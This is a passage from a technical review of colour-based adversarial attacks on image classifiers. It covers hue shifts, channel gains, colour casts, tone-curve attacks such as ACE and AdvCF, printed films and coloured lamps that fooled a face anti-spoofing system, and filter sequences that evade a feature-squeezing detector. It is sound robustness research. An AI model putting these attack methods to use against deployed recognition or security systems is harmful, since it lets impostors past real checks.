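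### Ten steps or a fine grid

A hue shift is a single angle on the colour wheel, which makes it poorly suited to this kind of gradient search. Suppose the search starts at 20 degrees and the loss peaks at 50. The first step goes to 65 degrees, the next returns to 20, and the remaining steps alternate between these two values. If the classifier errs only for shifts between 45 and 55 degrees, the search misses them. It also misses harmful shifts on the far side of the wheel if the loss dips in between.

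The search also treats shifts of 180 and −180 degrees as opposite limits, although they are the same half turn. A search that moves from 100 degrees to 145 and then 180 cannot continue to 190, even though 190 is the same shift as −170, which lies inside the interval.

A grid avoids both problems. Trying every whole degree takes 360 runs of the classifier, and every other shift is within half a degree of one tried, a difference that changes no channel by more than about 2/255. A harmful shift could still sit between two grid points, and Mohapatra and colleagues therefore argue for proving robustness instead of enumerating shifts. Their results suggest that the gap between the shifts proved harmless and the harmful ones found by the grid is often small. For the convolutional network, they proved that hue shifts of up to 108 degrees, on average, were harmless, and the grid found harmful ones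 at 118. For a second network, the figures were 58 and 87 degrees. This wider gap leaves more room for missed attacks, although a loose proof would also produce it.

Hsiung and colleagues rejected grid search because of the computation it requires. With K values for each of N components, a grid needs K^N runs, while their gradient search needs N × T × R steps, where T is the number of steps per component and R the number of random restarts. They compared the two on all five components together, with up to about a dozen grid values each. A full grid of twelve values has almost 250,000 combinations. The gradient search used ten steps and five restarts, or 250 steps in all, and succeeded more often. That is good evidence for using it with five components, but for one component the grid needs less computation by the same formulas, with K runs against 50 steps. Twelve values of hue are also 30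 degrees apart, which makes the grid coarse.

Experiments on rotation and translation show how much the choice of search method can matter. Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network with 76.0% accuracy. A 200-step gradient search lowered this to 63.1%, the worst of ten random tries to 47.8%, and a grid search to 31.4%. When they plotted the harmful rotation angles for individual images, the angles fell into separate ranges with harmless angles between them. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that accuracy fell only slightly further when a grid over the same three parameters grew from 775 points to 7,500.

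Colour may be easier to search than geometry, but Hsiung and colleagues call the loss landscape of their attack highly complex and non-convex. They report five restarts for the grid comparison but give no number for the single-component tests. The results also suggest a weak search. On CIFAR-10, the hue attack fooled the normally trained ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the images it had labelled correctly, about the same share as a single random hue shift achieved against VGG16 in 2018. On ImageNet it reached 34.3%, far below the success rate of almost 90% that Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues report for random search against the same architecture. Some of that difference comes from saturation, which the random search could change much more. However, adding the bounded saturation component to hue raised the ImageNet success rate only to about 40%.

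The 50.9% is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the worst hue shift, and the true figure is probably well below it. If anything, this makes the ranking of the components more reliable, because the search is most likely to miss harmful values of hue. The intervals for saturation, brightness and contrast are narrow, so a step of an eighth of the interval changes the image only slightly, and ten steps cover the range quite closely. The tie between the normal and defended ImageNet networks is less reliable. Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss across each interval for a few images, and the defended network's curves were flatter and smoother. If that holds generally, a grid search would lower the normal network's accuracy more than the defended one's.

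### Later evaluations

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *CARBEN*, built a website where users move sliders for each component and watch a classifier's prediction change, with a public leaderboard for robustness to the composite attack. Its CIFAR-10 entries show how little the usual robustness scores reveal about colour. A network trained with 100 million extra synthetic images kept 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong additive attacks, but 17.4% under the five other components combined. The network trained on composite attacks scored 41.9% and 70.3%. Across ten leading networks, the rank correlation between AutoAttack and the five-component attack was 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ten networks are too few to distinguish that from zero. (The main paper on the attack attaches the 0.16 to a different comparison, between random and learned orders.)

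Other researchers have since reused the components. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023) replaces the fixed sequence with an evolutionary search over sequences of different lengths, and *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) uses the attacks to compare network designs. Both describe a maximum hue interval of −360 to 360 degrees, which covers the hue circle twice and adds no colours beyond those in a single full turn.

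*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) returns to random sampling, drawing hue from the full circle and saturation and contrast factors from between 0.1 and 1.9. These ranges reduce the imbalance between the components, since a factor of 0.1 leaves an image almost grey. However, a single random draw measures only typical robustness.

Training on hue shifts has a drawback when the task depends on colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies camera-guided robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and tests them under coloured and bright spotlights. Its training method varies value, saturation, contrast and sharpness widely, but not hue. On a task that required picking the object of the right colour, the robot succeeded 88.8% of the time under attack, and without an attack it never grasped an object of the wrong colour. Training with narrower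 ranges for value and saturation reduced success under attack to 45.0%.

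## Per-channel gains, offsets and inverted colours

Another family of colour maps changes the red, green and blue values directly, using only multiplication and addition. A coloured lamp, a tinted filter or a badly set camera changes a picture in roughly the same way.

### Multiplying, adding and mixing

A gain multiplies a channel by a constant. With one gain per channel, the rule is

(r, g, b) → (a₁r, a₂g, a₃b)

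and anything above 1 is clipped to 1. The table shows what gains of (1.2, 1.0, 0.8), which strengthen red and weaken blue, do to four pixels.

| Pixel | After the gains | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | none → 30° | 0 → 0.33 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0.8), with red clipped from 1.2 | none → 60° | 0 → 0.20 |
| Orange-brown (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.96, 0.4, 0.16) | 20° → 18° | 0.75 → 0.83 |
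| Blue (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) | (0.24, 0.4, 0.64) | 220° → 216° | 0.75 → 0.63 |

The grey turns beige, while the orange-brown and the blue hardly change hue. A hue shift instead changes the hue of vivid colours and leaves greys alone. Moderate gains therefore can't turn a red car blue, and pure red stays a shade of red whatever the gains are. Changing the car from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) requires a red gain of 1/8 and a blue gain of 8, which would also turn the mid grey of the road bright blue, (0.06, 0.5, 1).

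Clipping makes the tint uneven. The same gains that give mid grey an orange tint turn white pale yellow. Every red value above 0.83 becomes 1, so faint detail in the red channel of a bright cloud disappears.

Equal gains on all three channels act like the contrast component of the composite attack and leave hue and saturation unchanged, as long as nothing clips. An offset adds a constant to a channel. Equal positive offsets act like an increase in that attack's brightness component. They keep the hue, lower the saturation and turn black into dark grey. Unequal offsets can tint black, which no gain can do. A gain below 1 combined with a positive offset looks like haze, because it compresses the range of tones and lightens the shadows.

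Channel mixing makes each new channel a weighted sum of the old three, with the nine weights forming a 3 by 3 matrix. For example, swapping red and blue turns the red car blue. Greys stay neutral if the weights in every row add up to the same number. Mixing can also merge different colours, which positive per-channel gains do only by clipping. If all three rows are identical, the picture becomes greyscale, and a red and a green with the same weighted sum become the same grey.

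### Coloured light and wrong white balance

A surface reflects roughly fixed shares of the red, green and blue light that falls on it. If a lamp gives out half as much blue light, the blue signal from every surface under it falls by about half, which is a blue gain of 0.5. A coloured filter over the lens has a similar effect. Per-channel gains only approximate these changes, because each camera channel covers a band of wavelengths and surfaces reflect unevenly within it.

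White balance is meant to correct for the colour of the light. The camera multiplies the raw sensor values by three gains, one per colour channel, and if it misestimates the light, the gains are wrong. The error in the saved file is no longer a plain gain, because the camera also adjusts hue, saturation and tone after white balance. A power-law brightness curve alone would only turn one gain into another: with an exponent of 1/2.2, doubling the light multiplies the stored number by 1.37.

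In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) therefore used a more flexible colour map to imitate these errors. They started from 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other renderings at five colour temperatures (2,850 to 7,500 kelvin) in two processing styles. For each rendering, they fitted a matrix that computes the new channels from nine quantities (the three original channels, their squares and their pairwise products). To recolour a new image, their program finds the 25 photographs with the most similar colour distributions and applies a weighted average of their matrices. The whole image is still recoloured by one rule, but that rule has 27 numbers instead of the three used by plain gains.

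They applied the ten settings to ImageNet's validation photographs, excluding 899 greyscale ones, producing 491,010 test images. The top-1 accuracy of six networks fell by between 10.2 points (VGG-19) and 11.2 points (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 losing 11.1. These are averages over settings that were not chosen to be harmful. One of the five temperatures is also usually close to the correct one, so a visibly wrong white balance probably lowers accuracy more than the average suggests.

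In a smaller test with real camera data, Afifi and Brown collected 518 raw photographs of CIFAR-10's object types and rendered them with professional software. The accuracy of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 fell about 6 points, from 79.2% with automatic white balance to 73.4% with the varied settings. On CIFAR-10's own test images, the imitated errors had lowered the same network's accuracy by about 14 points, from 93.3% to 79.7%. The imitated errors may therefore overstate the harm, although the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways.

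The physical accuracy of the colour changes mattered little for training. Adding simulated white-balance errors to the training images raised AlexNet's accuracy on the varied raw renderings from 73.4% to 78.8%, while random offsets in each channel raised it to 77.9%.

### Inverted colours

Colour inversion, f(x) = 1 − x, produces a photographic negative. It applies a fixed gain of −1 and offset of 1 to every channel, so there are no parameters to search over. The orange-brown pixel becomes (0.2, 0.6, 0.8), the same blue that half a turn of hue gave, but only because this pixel's largest and smallest channels happen to add up to 1. Inversion also swaps light and dark, so a pale pink (1, 0.8, 0.8) becomes a very dark teal (0, 0.2, 0.2), whereas half a turn of hue would make it pale cyan.

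Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on negatives. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.2% on ordinary images to 34.7% on negatives. Adding shifted and mirrored digits to the training set lowered accuracy on negatives further, to 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the deepest of five VGG-style networks fell from 84.0% to 47.9%. On 43 classes of German traffic signs, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 12.7%.

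The failure on traffic signs also depends little on colour. A greyscale negative changes only lightness, yet the accuracy of a network trained and tested on greyscale signs fell from 98.1% to 12.3% on negatives, almost the same loss as for the colour network. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 networks cope better because that dataset shows each type of object in many colours, while the pictures within a traffic-sign class closely resemble one another.

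They also tested ten people, who matched the signs to a chart of the classes without being told that some were negatives. Their accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.3% in colour and from 98.0% to 96.4% in greyscale. The chart and the signs' simple, distinctive shapes helped them, but the networks were choosing among the same 43 classes. These results are direct evidence that the recolouring preserved the label, at least for this task.

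### Fixed and random colour casts

Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, added colour casts, which are tints over the whole picture, to 50,000 ImageNet photographs by blending them with flat colours. They used 27 colours, covering every combination of 0, 127 and 255 in the three channels, and set transparency to 0.4. If the flat colour makes up 40% of the blend, each channel value x becomes 0.6x + 0.4c, where c is the flat colour's value in that channel. This is a fixed gain with an offset that depends on the colour.

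Every overlay compresses contrast by the same factor, so differences between the overlays come from the offsets. On ResNet50, which scored 85.8% on the originals, black, mid-grey and white overlays left accuracy between 79.4% and 82.7%. Pure red, blue, yellow and cyan lowered it to between 62.8% and 65.0%, green to 51.7% and magenta to 49.3%. Loss of contrast alone did little damage, and the tint did most of it. (The starting accuracy is about 10 points above the usual figure for this network on ImageNet's validation images, so the sample may include photographs from its training set.)

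Hu and Shi suspect that green is so harmful because the training photographs contain too much of it. Their results for magenta, green's opposite, fit this poorly, since magenta did slightly more damage to both ResNet50 and VGG19. Another possibility is that natural light varies mostly between blue and orange, which would make strong green and magenta casts rare in photographs. The damage also varied widely between networks. Under the green overlay, AlexNet fell from 71.6% to 11.6%, while GoogleNet fell only from 75.9% to 66.4%.

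The attack in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* uses random mixing. It draws nine weights between 0 and 1 and computes the new red channel as

r′ = s × (w₁r + w₂g + w₃b) / 3 + t

with three other weights each for green and blue. The scale s and offset t are fixed for each dataset. The weights average 0.5, so with the CIFAR-10 settings (s = 2, t = 0) the average matrix turns the picture grey, and a typical draw gives faded colours with a random tint. The settings for the other two datasets (s = 1, t = 30 on a scale of 255) also halve the contrast on average. Those datasets are Caltech256, with 257 categories of photographs, and TinyImageNet, with 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels.

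The table gives accuracy in per cent when all the test images share one random matrix, over 30 trials.

| Dataset and network | Original images | Average matrix | Worst of 30 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.6 | 76.5 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 92.7 | 60.2 | 37.8 |
| Caltech256, ResNet18 | 66.7 | 38.0 | 14.8 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet101 | 59.2 | 26.1 | 13.0 |

Drawing a new matrix for each image gave similar averages, such as 75.9% for VGG16. Despite its name, the attack does not use the classifier to choose the matrix, so these averages describe typical random mixing. The last column gives some idea of how much more an attacker could reduce accuracy by choosing the matrix. Picking the worst of the 30 separately for each image would reduce VGG16's accuracy to 53.6% or lower. However, some of the worst matrices may make the picture unrecognisable. If all nine weights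 are small, the image is nearly black, and the experiments did not check whether people could still recognise the objects.

Training on randomly mixed images removed most of the weakness on CIFAR-10. VGG16 then averaged 90.8% accuracy across the shared matrices and 89.2% on the worst one, but its accuracy on the original images fell by 2 points.

Fixed recolouring also affects much newer systems. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (Vohra, Jiang and Xu, 2026) tested four general-purpose vision-language models on 64 chest X-rays, shown in grey and in five standard scientific colour schemes, which are non-linear lookup tables rather than gains. The prompts told the models to ignore colour, but all four models' answers depended on the scheme. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least one colour scheme reversed the majority answer on 29 of the 64 X-rays, whereas asking again about the grey image reversed it on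 about 4.

### Casts chosen to cause errors

*Adversarial Color Film* (Hu and Shi, 2022) uses the flat overlay as an attack by simulating a translucent film in front of the lens. The film can have any of about 67 million combinations of colour and strength, with four strengths to choose from, for example between 0.3 and 0.6. A genetic algorithm searches these combinations using a population of candidates, each encoded as 26 binary digits. In each round, it replaces the tenth of the candidates that leave the classifier most confident in the true label with random ones, then recombines and mutates the rest. The search needs the classifier's confidence score but not its weights, and it stops when the classifier first gives a wrong label.

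The attack changed ResNet50's label on 95.9% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Magenta, the most damaging of the 27 fixed overlays, reduced a ResNet50's accuracy by about 43% of its starting value. Choosing a film for each image explains part of this difference, but the search could also use stronger films. At a strength of 0.6, a simple blend leaves only 40% of the original contrast.

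Hu and Shi then printed films and photographed a few types of object through them with an iPhone 6s. The classifier was wrong on 21 of 26 images indoors and 91 of 105 outdoors. The simulated film adds its own colour to dark areas, and the images look hazy. An ideal colour filter only absorbs light, so it cannot brighten black.

The AdvColor attack in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) searches only three gains. It targets the anti-spoofing model in a face recognition system, which classifies what the camera captures as a live face or a picture of one. The attacker holds up a picture of someone else and wants the model to accept it as live.

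The program converts the image to grey, using 0.3r + 0.59g + 0.11b, and then multiplies this grey value by a separate gain between 0 and 1 for each channel. The orange-brown pixel has a grey value of about 0.5, so gains of (1, 0.5, 0.2) turn it into (0.5, 0.25, 0.1). Every pixel gets the same hue and saturation, so only brightness varies across the picture. Applying the gains to the original colour channels would have kept the colour differences between skin, lips and clothing.

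Particle swarm optimisation chooses the gains. Thirty candidate filters start with random values for the three gains, and each then moves towards the best values it has found and the best the whole swarm has found. The search uses only the model's yes-or-no answer. The attack fooled CDCN++, an anti-spoofing network, on all 200 spoof images from the Replay-Attack dataset, after an average of 34 queries. Since the first 30 candidates are random, this average suggests that random guessing would have worked nearly as well on these digital images.

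To find light that works in a real room, Cao and colleagues had the program test each filter under 40 random changes of brightness, angle, position and blur, while preserving the score from a separate face-quality check. The search then took far more queries, an average of 24,315, or about 20 rounds of 30 filters. With coloured lamps shining on printed portraits, the attack fooled the anti-spoofing model more than 96% of the time and passed the whole recognition system 88% of the time. The pictures are obviously tinted, which Cao and colleagues argue hardly matters at an unattended entrance, so AdvColor provides little evidence about recolourings that have to look natural.

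*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* directly compares random and optimised light, but on simulated robots instead of image classifiers. A robot controller trained without colour changes completed between 58% and 89% of its tasks in normal light, depending on the set of tasks. A random coloured spotlight in each trial reduced this to between 8% and 22%, and an optimised one reduced it to zero, so most of the loss did not require optimisation. A spotlight also casts shadows and lights the scene unevenly, so three channel gains cannot fully describe its effect.

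### Scaling before an additive attack

A gain and offset can weaken a classifier even when they cause no errors on their own. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) rescaled greyscale test images, then ran an additive attack on them. This combines a global brightness rule with separate pixel changes, as Laidlaw and Feizi analyse in their theorem. Zhang and colleagues applied the same gain and offset to every image, and tried a handful of settings without searching for the worst.

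The main target was an MNIST network trained to resist additive changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. On the original digits, a Carlini–Wagner attack within that limit succeeded 9.7% of the time. One setting changes each pixel from x to 0.7x + 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, so white strokes stay white and the black background becomes dark grey. With this change, accuracy without the attack fell only from 98.2% to 98.1%, but the attack's success rate rose to 99.95%.

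Lower contrast makes this comparison somewhat unfair, because a change of 0.3 is larger relative to a fainter digit. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted successes under a limit reduced in proportion to the gain. With the rule 0.9x + 0.05, which shrinks contrast evenly around mid grey, the success rate was 75.2% under the original limit but 15.2% under the reduced one, so most of the apparent weakness came from the lower contrast. With 0.9x + 0.1, which has the same contrast but a lighter background, the success rate was 82.5% even under the reduced limit, and with 0.7x + 0.3 it was still 99.95%.

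The background itself evidently matters. MNIST backgrounds are almost entirely black, so adversarial training exposed the network to few grey ones. An additive attack also has more room on a grey background, because it can darken or lighten grey pixels but only lighten black ones.

The result was similar but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With the mapping 0.9x + 0.1, ordinary accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 86.1% on the original images, but the additive attack's success rate rose from 6.4% to 56.0% under the reduced limit.

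## Tone curves and photo filters

Unlike a gain, a tone curve can treat dark and bright values differently, so it can brighten the shadows of a photograph while barely changing the highlights. Photographers draw such curves by hand in Photoshop and Lightroom. Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE), from 2020, uses gradients to find a curve that makes a classifier fail. Zhao and colleagues later replaced its soft penalty on large changes with a hard limit and renamed the attack Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF).

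### Building the curve

Both attacks divide the range of intensities from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and give each piece one number θ, which sets its slope. For an intensity x in the k-th piece, the new intensity is

F(x) = [θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) θₖ] / (θ₁ + … + θ_K)

All the terms except the last add up the rises of the pieces entirely below x. The last term adds the rise of the k-th piece up to x. The curve starts at 0, and dividing by the total makes it end at 1, so black and white stay the same. If all the parameters are equal, F(x) = x and the picture doesn't change.

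A tone curve with four equal-width pieces and parameters (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which add up to 1, maps an intensity of 0.6 to 0.68. The first two pieces contribute 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The third runs from 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.6 is 40% of the way through it, so it contributes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The slope is 1.6 in the first piece and 0.8 in the other three, so the curve increases contrast in the shadows and reduces it everywhere else. Applied to all three channels, it turns the orange-brown pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) into (0.84, 0.52, 0.32). This makes the pixel paler, reducing its saturation from 0.75 to 0.62, but shifts its hue by only 3 degrees.

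If every parameter is positive, the curve rises throughout, so the brighter of two values in a channel stays brighter. The curve therefore can't produce a photographic negative or map two different tones to exactly the same value. However, a nearly flat segment can bring two tones so close that an image file with 256 levels stores them as the same number.

The published description is unclear about whether the three channels share one curve. Zhao and colleagues write that they process the channels independently, which suggests three curves, but their algorithm lists only K parameters. A shared curve would leave greys neutral and preserve which channel of a pixel is largest and which is smallest, so a blue sky could shift towards cyan but never become green. *ALA*, a later paper that compares several colour attacks, mentions green skies and purple rivers among ACE's images, so ACE probably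 uses a separate curve for each channel. Separate curves can tint greys, as unequal gains do. They also preserve the order of tones only within each channel. If one curve darkens red and another lightens green, a red flower that was lighter than the surrounding leaves can end up darker than them.

### A penalty and a hard limit

ACE keeps its parameters between 0 and 1, with a sum of 1, and minimises the margin loss plus a penalty:

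λ [(θ₁ − 1/K)² + … + (θ_K − 1/K)²]

The penalty is zero for the unchanged picture and grows as the parameters move away from 1/K. At ACE's usual setting of λ = 5, the four-piece curve above has a weighted penalty of 5 × 0.03 = 0.15, so it scores better than no change if it lowers the logit margin by more than 0.15. The penalty sets no hard limit, so the attack can use an extreme curve if it lowers the margin enough. A parameter can even fall to 0, which flattens part of the curve and merges tones. With λ = 0 the attack produced unrealistic colours.

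The penalty also depends on how finely the attack divides the curve. Drawing the same four-piece curve with 64 pieces makes each parameter's deviation 16 times smaller. There are 16 times as many deviations, but the penalty squares them, so the total penalty falls from 0.15 to about 0.009. With the 64 pieces ACE normally uses, λ = 5 is a fairly weak restraint on broad changes of tone.

AdvCF drops the penalty and clips each parameter to the range from 1/K to ε/K after every gradient step. The formula divides by the sum of the parameters, so only their ratios affect the curve. The bound therefore limits the steepest slope to ε times the flattest, however many pieces there are. With K = 4 and ε = 2, for instance, the range is 0.25 to 0.5. The parameters (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) fall partly outside it, but (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) are within it and give the same curve. The search starts with every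 parameter at 1/K, the bottom of the range, so it can't lower any of them at first, but it can flatten some pieces by raising the parameters of others.

The usual setting, K = 64 and ε = 16, still allows large changes. If the 13 darkest pieces have the largest permitted parameter and the other 51 have the smallest, an intensity of 0.2 becomes about 0.8. With ε = 4, no intensity can change by more than a third of the range.

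### ACE, AdvCF and ReColorAdv

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) tested the hard limit in *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space*, before the attack was renamed. They used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and built the adversarial images against Inception-v3. The table combines their results with those of the original ACE on the same photographs. An attack succeeds if it changes the label that the network gave the original photograph. For the four networks not used to build the adversarial images, the success rates cover only photographs to which that network and Inception-v3 originally gave the same label.

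| Attack | Largest channel change (of 255) | Inception-v3 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (I-FGSM, limit 2/255) | 2 | 99.1% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| ReColorAdv, original limits | 64 | 79.3% | 9.8% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| ReColorAdv, looser limits | 97 | 89.2% | 31.2% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 10.8% |
| ACE with penalty | 46 | 93.2% | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 12.4% |
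| Hard limit, K = 32, ε = 8 | 77 | 80.0% | 51.8% | 26.6% | 26.7% | 24.0% |
| Hard limit, K = 64, ε = 16 | 90 | 88.7% | 57.8% | 37.0% | 30.2% | 29.0% |

ACE with its penalty fooled Inception-v3 more often than ReColorAdv at either setting, and with a smaller maximum change. It was also allowed more search steps per image, up to 500 compared with 300 for ReColorAdv's original settings. The hard-limited version was slightly less successful against Inception-v3 but roughly twice as successful against three of the four unseen networks. It made larger colour changes, and errors that depend on large changes are less likely to be specific to one network.

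Zhao and colleagues compared AdvCF with other attacks more fairly. They adjusted the limits of the other gradient attacks until they fooled unseen networks about as often as AdvCF, and gave each 100 steps. ReColorAdv then succeeded against Inception-v3 90.0% of the time and AdvCF 88.7%, so ACE's earlier advantage disappeared. cAdv, which uses a neural network to add new colours to a greyscale copy of the photograph, reached 93.0%. ColorFool reached 60.2% with 500 random trials. AdvCF took 12 seconds per image, ReColorAdv and cAdv 15, and ColorFool 40. The case for AdvCF therefore depends more on its simple, adjustable rule than on its strength. Human raters preferred the images from ReColorAdv and cAdv.

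The next table gives AdvCF's success rates when the attacker builds images against the network in the first column and tests them on each of the other networks.

| Built against | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.5% | 37.8% | 26.6% | 23.7% | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.0% | 96.8% | 34.7% | 33.1% | 17.2% |
| VGG19 | 67.7% | 40.6% | 95.7% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
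| DenseNet-121 | 69.4% | 46.8% | 34.3% | 94.9% | 15.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 62.1% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 30.3% | 88.7% |

Attack success depended more on the target network than on the network used to make the images. Images from any source network fooled AlexNet more than 60% of the time and Inception-v3 less than 18%. AlexNet's accuracy also fell sharply under a fixed green overlay, so many of its errors here may come from the strong recolouring rather than the optimisation. Random curves of equal strength would be a useful baseline. The original ACE transferred much less. For example, only 6.3% of its images built against AlexNet fooled ResNet-50.

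Transfer was easier in scene recognition, where the network classifies places instead of objects. On 600 photographs from 60 kinds of place, AdvCF images fooled unseen networks 38% to 79% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that different scenes contain many of the same things, which makes networks less confident in their top answer.

The colour changes also survive image processing better than additive noise. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, strong JPEG compression cut the additive attack's success rate from 99.1% to 25.7%, while the hard-limited curve's fell only from 88.7% to 46.8%. Compression alone changed 9.0% of labels. Greyscale conversion undid more of the curve's effect.

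### More pieces, looser limits and random search

AdvCF succeeds more often as K or ε increases. A larger K lets it treat similar tones more differently, and a larger ε allows sharper differences between adjacent pieces. Its success rate levels off within 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues found that using 8 pieces instead of 64 cut the running time by a quarter but lowered the success rate by 15%.

ACE's success rate also rose slightly with K. Part of that increase may come from the penalty, which weakens as K grows even when λ is fixed. AdvCF's ratio limit doesn't weaken with K, so its results show the effect of extra pieces more clearly.

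Zhao and colleagues also tried a random search that draws every parameter uniformly from the permitted range. Even with ten times as many trials, it succeeded far less often than the gradient search, and adding pieces made it worse. They attribute this to the number of possible curves, which grows exponentially with K.

Random search explores tone curves less well when they have many pieces, because the effects of the random parameters average out. The height of the curve at mid-grey depends on the sum of the lower half of the parameters, divided by the sum of all of them. With 64 random parameters, steep and flat pieces largely cancel out, so at ε = 16 a typical random curve moves mid-grey by only about 0.03, compared with about 0.13 for four pieces. The permitted maximum is about 0.44 in both cases. With many pieces, nearly all the curves that random search tries therefore differ only slightly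 from the original tones. It almost never tries a curve that brightens all the shadows, which a gradient search can find by raising neighbouring parameters together.

Random guesses worked better than gradient steps for rotation and translation, but those attacks had only three parameters. ColorFool, which also relies on random guesses, improved only from 64.6% to 65.4% on the competition photographs when allowed 1,500 trials instead of 1,000.

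### Ordinary filters and optimised ones

Instagram filters recolour photographs too, and people use them to make pictures more attractive. Zhao and colleagues tested two of them, Nashville and Toaster, and then had AdvCF search for a harmful curve that gave a similar look. This version minimises

margin loss + λ × (squared distance between the recoloured and the filtered image)

with λ = 0.0001. The search starts from the original photograph.

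| Image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.1% |
| Nashville filter | 86.2% |
| AdvCF curve guided by Nashville | 8.7% |
| Toaster filter | 87.8% |
| AdvCF curve guided by Toaster | 8.5% |

The filters alone cost the network 7 to 9 points, and optimisation cost it almost 80 more. An attractive style is evidently not enough to explain the failures. (In the first version of the paper, the filters lowered accuracy by 13.4% and 12.2%, which supports the same conclusion.)

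The optimised images may not match the filters closely. A competition photograph is 299 pixels square and has about 268,000 channel values. If every value differs from the filtered image by 0.1, the distance term adds only about 0.27 to the loss, so a modest improvement in the logit margin can outweigh a visible departure from the style. The images may have matched better in practice, since the published examples do resemble the filters.

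These guided images were also fragile under mild JPEG compression, which reduced the Nashville version's success rate from 93.2% to 26.9%, while the hard-limited curve without a style target kept 50.1%. This is probably because the style term limits further colour changes once the label has changed, leaving the image only just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary.

Models that judge the quality of a photograph were harder to fool than object classifiers. Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that people had rated highly and tried to push their scores from NIMA, a model that predicts such ratings, below 5, the usual cut-off between low and high quality. The two guided versions succeeded on 25.6% and 39.3% of the photographs, while two additive attacks succeeded on all of them. In *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter*, Zhao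 used the same type of curve to attack another quality model. With a limit of ε = 16, 48% of images stayed above the quality threshold. With a looser limit of 64 and 256 pieces, 22% did. Some of the images were badly over-coloured. The Nashville version also failed to reach its intended style, because the optimisation had to prioritise lowering the score.

### Training on optimised curves

Zhao and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 images attacked by AdvCF, with K = 64 and ε = 8. They compared it with an undefended network of the same design and one trained on additive attacks. The table gives accuracy on 9,500 test images.

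| Test images | Undefended | Trained on AdvCF | Trained on additive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| AdvCF | 7.1% | 54.0% | 16.5% |
| ColorFool | 7.4% | 42.4% | 0.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.2% | 8.5% | 20.1% |
| Additive attack (I-FGSM) | 7.8% | 5.5% | 49.6% |

Training on AdvCF raised accuracy under that attack from 7.1% to 54.0% but lowered accuracy on the original images by 8.4 points. Much of the protection carried over to ColorFool, which also makes broad colour changes, although it uses random trials and different rules for different regions. Against ReColorAdv, training on additive attacks worked better than training on AdvCF. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that ReColorAdv's changes are more local than those of a tone curve, and closer to separate pixel changes.

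Training on one kind of attack can also make a network weaker against another. Additive training lowered accuracy under ColorFool from 7.4% to 0.7%, and AdvCF training slightly lowered accuracy under the additive attack. A network's accuracy under AdvCF is therefore a poor measure of its general robustness.

Even against AdvCF, the trained network's 54.0% accuracy depends on the attack's limits. Accuracy was higher when the attacker used a smaller ε than in training, and lower when the attacker used a larger ε or more pieces. It stayed well above the undefended network's 7.1% in every setting tested.

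### One filter sequence for every image

ACE and AdvCF compute a new curve for each photograph and need the network's weights. In *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021) used only the network's outputs to look for a single sequence of filters that would fool it on most images. They wrote their own versions of five Instagram filters: Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark. Clarendon brightens light areas and darkens dark ones, and Juno strengthens reds and yellows.

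Each filter has two adjustable numbers. The intensity controls the effect itself, such as how much light a filter adds. The strength s blends the filtered image x* with its input x:

(1 − s)x + s x*

The search has two levels. An outer genetic algorithm recombines and alters sequences of filters, and an inner search adjusts the numerical settings of each sequence. The best sequences change many labels while evading a detector called feature squeezing. It makes a simplified copy of an image, with fewer colour levels and less fine detail, and flags the image if the network's predictions for the two versions differ too much.

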